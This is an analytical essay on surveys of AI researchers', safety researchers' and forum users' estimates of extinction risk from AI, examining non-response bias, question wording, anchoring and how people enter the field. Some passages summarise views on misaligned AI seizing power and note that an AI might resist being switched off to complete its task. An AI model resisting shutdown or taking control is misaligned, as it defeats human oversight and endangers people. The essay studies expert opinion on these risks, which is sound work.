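Even a badly biased survey can measure a change in opinion if the bias stays the same. For example, worried researchers, defined here as those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, might reply 1.5 times as often as everyone else in both years. If their share of the field rose from 30% to 40%, their share of respondents would rise from 39% to 50%. The survey would overstate the worried share by about ten points in each year, but it would overstate the rise by only about one point. More generally,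 if worried researchers reply r times as often as others, the odds that a respondent is worried are r times the odds in the field. If r is the same in both years, it cancels out of the ratio between the two years' odds. Christiano also argued that non-response interferes less with tracking how a community's views change than with measuring their level.

The cancellation fails if r changes, and even a small change could matter. Across the three versions of the extinction question combined, about 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. If AI Impacts divided respondents among the versions in the same proportions in both years, random sampling error would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. A change in who replied is a more serious alternative explanation than sampling error.

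The share of respondents who are worried could rise from 47% to 51% without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 47% of the field was worried in both 2023 and 2024, and that everyone was equally likely to reply in 2023, at a rate of 15%. If the rate had fallen by 2024 to 10.9% among worried researchers and 9.2% among the others, the overall response rate would be 10% and 51% of respondents would be worried, which matches the actual 2024 figures.

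There is no direct evidence that the mix of people who responded changed between the surveys, but it plausibly could have. In January 2024 newspapers around the world reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of human extinction. More of the people invited that December would have known what the survey was about, and many had received an invitation from AI Impacts the year before. This would have given people who shared Dietterich's objections more reason to ignore the email, and people frightened of AI more reason to open it. The publicity could also have drawn in sceptics who wanted to correct the headlines. AI Impacts could look for signs of a shift by comparing people who answered at once with those who needed several reminders, since reluctant participants may be more like the people who never answered.

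Item non-response also complicates an earlier comparison. Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and that the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. This apparent fall in pessimism may partly reflect who answered. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, against 95% a year later, and 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question. If those who did not answer were less worried than those who did, the 2022 figures were too high. But to explain the whole fall in the share, more than nine in ten of them would have had to give a probability below 10%, compared with 52% of those who answered. Non-response can therefore probably account for only part of the fall. Mean answers to the two direct questions about extinction or disempowerment hardly changed between those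 years.

### The O'Donovan survey

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 50% more than ESPAI did in 2023, and asked them in an open question to name their main concern about AI. Portfolio.hu reports that only 3% named existential risk, which seems at first to contradict ESPAI.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, so non-response is an even greater problem for it than for ESPAI. If we assume nothing about the people who did not reply, the share of all those invited whose main concern is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace adds that O'Donovan and colleagues did not explain clearly how they chose whom to invite, apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys and do not seem to have reported any attempt to measure non-response bias. Grace is defending her own survey, but these criticisms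 are reasonable.

The two surveys could produce different results even if both were perfect, because they asked different questions. ESPAI asks how likely a catastrophe is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked which problem concerned respondents most. A researcher may think that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction some day and be certain that it is already spreading false information. She may well name false information as her main concern, because it is happening now and she can do something about it. An open question also favours whatever comes to mind first, and anyone who names another problem counts as not naming extinction, however dangerous they think AI is.

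*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, shows how far such rankings can differ from other judgments of the same risks. The experts chose the three areas, out of 24, in which they were most concerned about AI causing harm between 2025 and 2030. They also rated the severity of the risks in their own areas of expertise. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth for severity. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the experts' lists. If each expert had chosen one area instead of three, most areas would have been chosen even less often.

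In the 2023 ESPAI, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%. If O'Donovan's respondents had similar beliefs and everyone that alarmed had named existential risk as their main concern, the figure would have been about 10% instead of 3%. Either most people this alarmed name something else as their main concern, or O'Donovan's respondents were less alarmed. Only a survey that asked the same people both questions could settle which. The difference between the two surveys is not evidence of a change over time, because both the questions and the respondents differed.

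### People who never received an invitation

Non-response concerns only people on the invitation list. Even a response rate of 100% would leave out researchers who were not on it. The most important gap is at the frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models but publish less and less at the six venues. Their researchers know a good deal about the newest systems.

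Later surveys may have missed more researchers at frontier companies than earlier ones did. If a researcher who published at NeurIPS in 2022 joined a frontier company and stopped publishing, AI Impacts could invite her in 2023 but not in 2024. Suppose for illustration that a tenth of all researchers work at such companies, and that 70% of them give AI catastrophe a probability of at least 10%, compared with 45% of everyone else. The overall share is 47.5% if the invitation list includes all the company researchers and 45% if it includes none, so their gradual disappearance from the list could hide a rise of up to 2.5 points. If company researchers were less worried than others, losing them would make the field look more worried.

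Some employees of frontier AI companies have publicly given high estimates of the risk from AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, as putting the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangers from AI, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at 10% or more, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

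Palisade recruited its interviewees through its own contacts, and acknowledges that the people who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say and that safety staff were overrepresented. Engineers who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to appear in a series of interviews about it. When AI Impacts compared industry with academia in 2023, both groups had a median estimate of at least 5%, but "industry" included every kind of company, and only employees who still publish.

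AI ethics researchers are also missing. Mitchell objected that AI Impacts does not invite authors from FAccT and AIES, the field's leading conferences. Many ethics researchers care more about present harms such as discrimination, so including them might lower the average estimate of extinction risk. Adding both ethics researchers and company researchers would make the list more complete but could leave the average almost unchanged.

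The Forecasting Research Institute reaches company staff by choosing participants individually. Its monthly survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes key technical staff at frontier companies as well as highly cited scientists, economists and policy experts. Selecting people this way lets the institute include those who never publish, but it makes the results depend on the institute's judgment of who counts as an expert. AI Impacts does not rely on such judgment, but it misses people who have stopped publishing.

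## How question wording and answer format change the estimates

Even if every invited researcher had replied, the results would still depend on how AI Impacts asked about the danger. In 2023, two similar versions of its extinction question produced means 3.2 percentage points apart, a larger difference than the 2.1-point rise in the mean for the general question between 2023 and 2024. In an experiment on college graduates, a new answer format lowered the median estimate by a factor of several hundred thousand. Repeating a question word for word makes comparisons over time much less vulnerable to this problem. But people can come to interpret the same words differently, and they can adopt estimates they hear from each other.

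### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions at random. The general version asks how likely "future AI advances" are to cause extinction or disempowerment. Another asks how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is to cause it. The last repeats the general version and adds "within the next 100 years". Grace and colleagues report these results:

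| Version | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Inability to control | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Within 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |

The answers about inability to control are too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the question about inability to control had the higher median and mean in both years. The 2023 gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 gap of 4.8 points is in the same direction, but so few people answered that it could by itself be due to chance.

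The medians make the effect look larger than it is because answers cluster at round numbers. In 2023, 51.4% of people given the control version answered 10% or more, so the median for that group only just reached 10%.

One likely explanation is that naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer statement that includes it. Respondents who read only "future AI advances" have to think of their own route to extinction, and may not think of a convincing one. Some respondents may also have read the control version as conditional, assuming that people are unable to control advanced AI and then estimating how likely extinction would be, which would give a higher number.

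Limiting the question to the next 100 years had less effect. The mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general version, as expected for a shorter period, but a gap of that size could be due to chance. If the gap is accurate, respondents expect nearly nine-tenths of the risk to fall within the next century.

Comparing different versions of the question across years can easily create a false trend. The 2024 mean for the general version, 18.3%, is 3.9 points higher than the 2023 mean for the 100-year version, but almost half of that difference comes from the wording. Within each version, the means moved by only about a point or less between 2022 and 2023. The effect of wording was therefore fairly stable, although the 2022 samples were too small to detect a change of less than about four points.

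### Other changes of format

In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of 9% in ESPAI's older question, which assumes that HLMI exists. Almost all of them also answered one of the extinction questions, where the means were between 14.4% and 19.4%. This is strange, because assuming that HLMI exists should make catastrophe more likely. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have kept the 9% down, or some respondents may not consider permanent disempowerment extremely bad.

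The answer format also affects the apparent trend. Only the older question showed a clear fall in worry between 2022 and 2023, so a journalist could have reported either growing optimism or unchanged worry from the same survey.

Answer format affects date estimates even more. AI Impacts asks half of respondents for the year by which HLMI has a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* combines the two with equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, so expected dates had clearly moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, counts such framing effects among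 the main limitations of expert surveys.

Not every change of wording matters. When AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. Their answers did not differ noticeably from the other half's.

### From 2% to one in 30 million

The largest known effect of format comes from a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 912 college graduates. The institute ran it alongside its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters. Asked for percentages, the median graduate in the survey gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

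In a follow-up, graduates from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%, and a hundred times lower than the listed odds of dying from lightning.

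The institute introduced the examples and the "1-in-X" format together, so either or both could have changed the estimates. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* blamed the many examples of rare events, while another expected the format to have a similar effect by itself, since people see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries. One good test, proposed by a commenter, would be to show some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

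The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for chances below 1% but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Readers may see 1 in 700 as a larger chance than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. If some graduates made this mistake, they would have written a larger X to express a larger risk.

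In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% could also mean something far smaller. Someone who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant a tiny number. She adds that, as far as she knew in October 2025, only one study had observed the effect. Even if the effect is real, the answers people give after seeing such examples may be no more reliable than ordinary ones.

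Her last reason is that people who think more about AI risk would probably come across other rare events and lower their estimates. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The median graduate also gave 5% for extinction from any cause before the median fell to 1 in 15 million, and rounding a tiny number to the nearest percent would not produce 5%. The argument from people who have thought a lot about AI risk is also inconclusive, because those who find the danger negligible may stop thinking about it. Still, researchers have more quantitative training than most graduates, and many had at least discussed the subject before. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's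 experts, most of whom already had views on these questions.

Even if a change of format lowered researchers' answers only tenfold, their median of 5% would become 0.5%. The institute said in 2023 that it was working on better ways to forecast low probabilities, but no one seems to have published a test of the two formats on AI researchers. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a comment on the institute's plans, suggests asking for the order of magnitude first. A respondent would pick a range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and then narrow it down.

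The percentage format can also hide changes over time. A researcher's estimate could rise a thousandfold, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, but she may well answer 0% both times. Some surveys don't allow a more precise answer. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) measured estimates of extinction with a slider that starts at 0% and moves in steps of 1%, so respondents couldn't choose anything between 0% and 1%.

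Answer format also matters a lot in polls of the public. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its earlier finding that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. When the polling firm YouGov let people choose up to three likely causes of extinction in 2023, only about 17% chose AI, against 55% for nuclear war. The two results give very different impressions of how worried Americans are, but they need not conflict, because someone who gives AI a 15% chance could still leave it off a list of three.

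### The same words with new meanings

AI Impacts has avoided most of these problems in its own surveys by hardly changing its questions. But if respondents in different years understand the same wording differently, they are in effect answering different questions.

Researchers do not always read a question as its author intended. One sign is the long gap between the dates they give for HLMI and for the automation of every occupation. Grace and her colleagues tested the questions in interviews and suspect that some people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although they are asked to consider only whether automation would be feasible.

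The meaning of "advanced AI" has probably changed since summer 2022, when most respondents had to imagine a machine that could discuss almost any subject. By December 2024, they could picture a better version of a chatbot they used at work. This might lower their estimates, because a familiar program that makes silly mistakes does not seem very threatening, or raise them, because the imagined machine now seems real. Field cites research in which the release of ChatGPT significantly affected how people saw progress towards human-level AI. The word "future" also covers fewer advances than it did, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the mid-2022 survey and the next one.

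"Disempowerment" is even vaguer. Grace admits that it is not entirely clear which disasters respondents have in mind, and that some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. Suppose a researcher gives a 4% chance to extinction and a separate 6% chance to a future in which people gradually hand over all important decisions to AI and can never take them back. In 2023 she thinks of disempowerment as a violent takeover, which she expects would end in extinction anyway, so she answers 4%. Two years later she has read about slower ways of losing control and decides that they count, so she answers 10%. Her answer has more than doubled even though her beliefs about the future haven't changed.

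We have no direct evidence that many respondents changed their reading in this way, and some may have shifted in the other direction. AI Impacts could check this fairly easily, because it already asks test respondents to think aloud while they take the survey. It could repeat these interviews in every wave and compare what people take the key words to mean. Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately would also help.

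### Copying the published number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have recently seen. Few researchers have a method for calculating the probability of extinction, so a published figure may influence them strongly. The 2023 invitation linked to a page about the 2022 results, though Grace points out that readers had to scroll some way down to reach the extinction question. Many of those invited in December 2024 had probably heard, after the publicity that January, that researchers put the risk at 5% or 10%.

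If people copy a published 5%, the median tends to stay at 5% even when independent opinion is changing. If they copy a published 10% instead, the median can double. Suppose 48% of respondents would answer 10% or more on their own, but one in twenty, whatever their own opinion, writes 10% because they remember it from the news. The share answering 10% or more is then 0.95 × 48 + 5 = 50.6%, so the median rises from 5% to 10%.

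But the same copying would lower the mean slightly, from 16.2% to 15.9%, because 10% is below the average answer. The actual mean rose to 18.3% in 2024, so copying 10% cannot be the whole explanation. Widespread copying should also have drawn the answers closer together. In 2023 the middle half of answers spanned 19 points for the general version and 29 for the control version. The quartiles Hanania read from the 2024 chart are 24 points apart, so there is no sign that the answers converged.

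Language models' answers vary less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered ESPAI's general question, with its wording unchanged. Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, and told it to use as many decimal places as it needed. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

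This agreement is very weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same text. Kauk thinks their answers reflect training data, including published expert polls, and developers' choices in aligning the models, and are probably not independent judgments. The models mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. More expensive models tended to give higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability, but this pattern does not show that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately.

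The result is better evidence of how widely a number has spread. The models did not simply repeat the researchers' 2023 median of 5% on this question, and more than half of the models came out before AI Impacts published the 2024 median of 10%. The figure could come from the control version, public statements, or a blend of many estimates. Newer models did not give higher answers than older ones, but their answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for earlier ones.

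Researchers now use chatbots every day, and a researcher who asks one how likely AI is to cause human extinction will probably get an answer near 10%. If she repeats that figure in a survey, developers may later train new models on the published result. AI Impacts could measure how much earlier estimates influence respondents by showing a random half of them a previous result before asking the question, then checking how much closer their answers are to it than the other half's.

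## Surveys of AI safety researchers

No published survey seems to have asked AI safety researchers for the same probability of catastrophe in both 2023 and 2025. The nearest figures come from two surveys published in 2021 and one from February 2026, whose medians lie between 10% and 30%. They suggest that safety researchers are more worried than machine-learning authors, but the surveys differ so much in what they asked and whom they invited that someone could use them to argue for either a rise or a fall.

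### Two surveys from 2021

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a May 2021 survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 (38%) replied. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote directly to MIRI's researchers and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts to pass the survey on to their colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

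Bensinger asked two questions, neither with a time limit, about how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question, and AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended in the second. The median answer was 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One respondent put both risks at about 2%, while another put both above 95%.

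These answers surprised Bensinger. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability of more than 10% to a claim much like his research question. In 2021, only 11 (58%) of the 19 respondents who did technical or strategy research at those organisations did so. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that his prediction may have been wrong from the start. Without a survey from 2017, there is no way to tell whether opinion shifted.

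AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), a list of existing surveys as of May 2023, included only one other survey of safety and governance experts. This was *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, which was sent to 135 researchers and received 75 replies (56%). Its main purpose was to compare ways an existential catastrophe might happen, so respondents assumed that AI had caused one and estimated how likely it was that each of five scenarios had occurred. They also estimated the chance of such a catastrophe. The median estimate was 10% and the mean 23% with no time limit, and 5% and 12% respectively for the next 50 years.

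The median of these answers was only a third of the median for Bensinger's misalignment question, even though they also cover catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. The difference is partly due to who replied. Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The MIRI respondents gave a mean of 80% on the misalignment question. Excluding them would lower Bensinger's overall mean from 40% to about 35%, which is less than a third of the gap between the two surveys' means.

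The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference. Carlier and his colleagues had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which could make a low answer look normal. Bensinger let people write any number. He also warned that some respondents knew he considered the risk high and may have adjusted their answers to suit him.

The two surveys went to several of the same organisations and came out within weeks of each other, yet their medians were 20 points apart. If two later surveys used different methods, only a very large change of opinion between them would be distinguishable from an effect of the methods.

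### Doubts about alignment in 2023 and 2024

Two sources cover the period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were new, but neither gives a usable average. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), from the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and what their best guess at its probability was. Many had little confidence in their answers and complained that the question was unhelpful. The interviewer also changed the questions as the interviews went on. Participants were chosen partly for their diversity of opinion, and nobody from MIRI was available.

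The interviews are more useful for understanding why safety researchers disagree. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI system seizes power, and two explicitly rejected it. One of the two, Alex Turner, said older arguments relied on AI taking people's requests too literally, whereas language models usually grasp what people mean. He still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a person ordered it. Nora Belrose gave takeover about a 1% chance. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she gave about a 5% chance. How pessimistic she appears in a survey would therefore depend on which of these outcomes it asked about.

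In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, asked more directly about the prospects for alignment. It recruited people through open posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and its *Survey for alignment researchers!* offered charitable donations for responses until 9 March. Eligible researchers needed current grant funding for alignment work. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that about 125 alignment researchers took part. There is no response rate because there was no invitation list.

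Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Most did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio says on its website that fewer than one in ten believed present methods would solve the core problem in time. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

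This question comes closer than any other in these surveys to measuring the odds of solving alignment, but it records agreement on a five-point scale rather than a probability. A researcher who gives current methods a 40% chance of success and one who gives them 1% may both disagree that the field is on track. Someone may also expect current methods to fail but later ones to succeed. AE Studio, which itself researches neglected approaches, concludes from the result that the field should try more of them. The answers do fit that conclusion.

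AE Studio also asked respondents to predict what their colleagues would say, and they were often wrong. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the community did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were that the field would make significant progress on alignment before AGI. A safety researcher's impression that colleagues are becoming more pessimistic is therefore weak evidence that they are.

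AE Studio does not seem to have repeated its survey, and other possible sources have no published risk estimates that could be used instead. Since 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run a meeting for people who work on threats to humanity. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes the guests as a deliberate mix of people working on different kinds of problem, rather than those doing the most valuable work. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024), written after the February 2024 meeting, summarises more than 25 private conversations about what the field needed rather than how likely catastrophe is. A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* offered to share the results of a survey about p(doom), but only privately.

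A regular series of surveys may now be starting. In July 2026, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) announced the second of a series of monthly polls. A panel of 14 alignment researchers had already answered it. Asking the same panel some of the same questions each year could show how opinions change from 2026 onwards.

### The leaders' summit of 2026

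In February 2026, CEA's summit organisers asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 respondents who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, would arrive by 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to give a higher probability of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

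Some of the disagreement was about alignment. In memos written for the meeting, some attendees argued that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought that current models were still misaligned in ways that would be extremely dangerous in more capable systems. The organisers did not ask attendees how likely alignment was, so nobody knows how many held each view.

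The survey asked respondents how the community should divide its resources. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted to put more into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards putting less into preventing misaligned AI takeover (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). This doesn't necessarily mean they had become less worried about misalignment, because someone can think a danger is serious and still want extra resources to go to one that gets less attention.

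Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the organisers had invited people from one intellectual cluster, centred on offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He estimated that this cluster represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and threats to humanity. He also pointed out that the organisers' reading list included widely read memos in which prominent members of the cluster urged more work on human takeover. He thought that polling attendees on priorities after they had read these memos would mostly amplify existing voices.

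An organiser accepted that the event had selected for certain views, but thought Kulveit was overstating the effect of the memos. The organisers had picked out some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, which heavily favoured memos about human takeover. Many people had probably completed the survey before reading any memos or seeing the full agenda, although the organiser lacked complete data on this.

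The memos were mainly about priorities, so they matter more for the answers about resources than for the 25% median. The choice of guests could affect both. Another critic listed five groups outside the cluster, including MIRI, academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. One attendee thought that about half of the five had decent representation. More guests from MIRI would probably have raised the average, judging by the answers people at MIRI gave in 2021, and more academics would probably have lowered it.

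### Why the figures do not form a trend

The published averages invite a comparison between 2021 and 2026:

| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, research question | future drastically less valuable than it could have been | too little technical safety research | none | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021, misalignment question | future drastically less valuable than it could have been | AI not doing what its deployers intended | none | 30% | about 40% |
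| Published June 2021 | existential catastrophe | AI, including misuse | none | 10% | 23% |
| February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | any | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The median more than doubled by 2026 if the baseline is the survey by Carlier and his colleagues. It rose by a quarter if the baseline is Bensinger's question about research, and fell by a sixth if it is his question about misalignment. There is no good reason to prefer one of these baselines, because none of them comes from the question the summit organisers asked.

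We cannot tell whether the differences in wording make the 2026 figures higher or lower overall. The 2100 deadline should lower them, but the 2026 question did not mention AI, so it also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which should raise them. The outcomes also overlap only partly. Some summit respondents said they would not count it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed power to AI systems that share their values, but others may have counted it, and under Bensinger's wording it might be a very good future. Bensinger's wording, unlike the summit's, could also include a future in which people keep control but AI leads them to settle for a small part of what they could have achieved.

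Such details can greatly change an individual's answer. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 50% on the misalignment question, then added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer would be more like 15%. The two answers differ by 35 points, more than any two medians in the table, though the respondent's opinion had not changed.

The groups also differ. Bensinger tried to reach everyone who researched long-term AI topics at particular organisations, whereas the summit was a small event for leaders from across the field, including non-researchers. A new survey could reuse his exact questions but not his invitation list, because the Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

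### How people enter and leave the field

Even an ideal series of surveys of safety researchers could mislead readers about how the evidence had changed people's views. Most researchers enter the field because they think the danger is serious. Those who stop believing this have a reason to leave, and if they do, the next survey will not include them. A commenter on the summit results noted that estimates of when AGI will arrive have the same problem, since people who think it is far off are less likely to make AI safety their career.

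A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose people work on AI safety only while they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The field starts with eight people at 10%, four at 20% and two at 40%, for a mean of 17%. Reassuring evidence then leads everyone to halve their estimate. The eight who were at 10% are now at 5% and leave. The remaining six have a mean of 13%, so the field's average has fallen by about a fifth, although everyone's estimate fell by half.

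Alarming evidence has a similarly muted effect on the mean. If everyone's estimate doubles, the mean among the original fourteen researchers rises to 34%. But sixteen outsiders whose estimates rose from 5% to 10% now join the field, bringing the mean down to 21%. In this model, the field's size is a better indicator of opinion than its mean estimate, because the field shrinks from 14 to 6 people after reassuring evidence and grows to 30 after alarming evidence. In reality, the field's size also depends on how much money is available for salaries.

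Real people change careers more slowly than this, and for other reasons. Someone who no longer believes in the danger may stay for the salary or for friends. Others may leave because they think the problem is hopeless, which would lower the average estimate of risk by removing the most pessimistic people. None of these surveys followed people who had left the field, so there is no direct measure of how many left or why.

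About 40% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey had been involved in the field for two years or more, so around 60% had joined since early 2022. Most respondents therefore could not have taken part in the 2021 surveys as safety researchers. If the field kept growing at a similar rate, a 2025 survey would also have included many people who were not in the field in 2023, and comparing the averages from those two years would require correcting for the change in membership.

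### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

The high estimates among safety researchers may be some evidence about the strength of the arguments if people become worried after learning them. If people were already worried when they began studying the subject, the estimates mainly reflect who chose to study it. Field's survey offers some evidence on which comes first, since the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

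Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

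Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research, rather than from rejecting its premises. This is plausible, since someone who has never heard that an AI system might resist being switched off in order to complete its task has little reason to doubt that people could switch it off. But knowledge and concern could also increase each other, if a person reads a little, becomes worried and then reads more.

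The correlation may also come largely from the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. The familiarity scale runs from 0 to 4, and a standard deviation of about 1.3 is realistic. If the safety researchers scored 2.5 points higher on it than everyone else, their much lower agreement that risks are overstated would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without them.

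Field also tested cause and effect more directly in a small experiment. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked for the same ratings before and after they read it. The texts were an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Ratings moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

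Reading one safety argument did not produce much concern. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge makes people worry, because participants spent just a few minutes on the text, while someone who joins the field may spend months on the arguments. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have missed a modest effect.

Far more machine-learning researchers came across these arguments after 2023 than before. If learning the arguments causes concern, estimates should have risen among researchers who had previously ignored the subject. If concern comes first, wider familiarity with the arguments would have changed few researchers' views. Surveying the same researchers repeatedly about their familiarity and their concern would show which tends to change first.

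## Surveys of forum participants and forecasts on prediction platforms

Readers of LessWrong, where much of the argument about p(doom) takes place, did not become noticeably more pessimistic between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. In the site's yearly survey, their median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity by 2100 fell from 35% to 30%, while the ESPAI median doubled over almost the same period. But the LessWrong question covers every kind of catastrophe, and only a few hundred volunteers answer it. Prediction platforms can supply a new figure every day, but people who bet on human extinction could not collect their winnings if they were right.

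### A question that changed direction

LessWrong's users run the survey themselves, and in some years, such as 2021, nobody runs it. Only 61 people took the 2020 survey, compared with 3,083 in 2016. A user called Screwtape has run it since 2022, when 186 people took part, according to *2022 Survey Results*. He was drafting another survey in November 2025, but no results from it seem to have been published.

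| Survey | Took part | Answered this question | What they estimated | Median risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 186 | 161 | chance of avoiding catastrophe | 30% | 40.8% |
| 2023 | 558 | 493 | chance of avoiding catastrophe | 35% | 42.4% |
| 2024 | 279 | 236 | chance of catastrophe | 30% | 38.7% |

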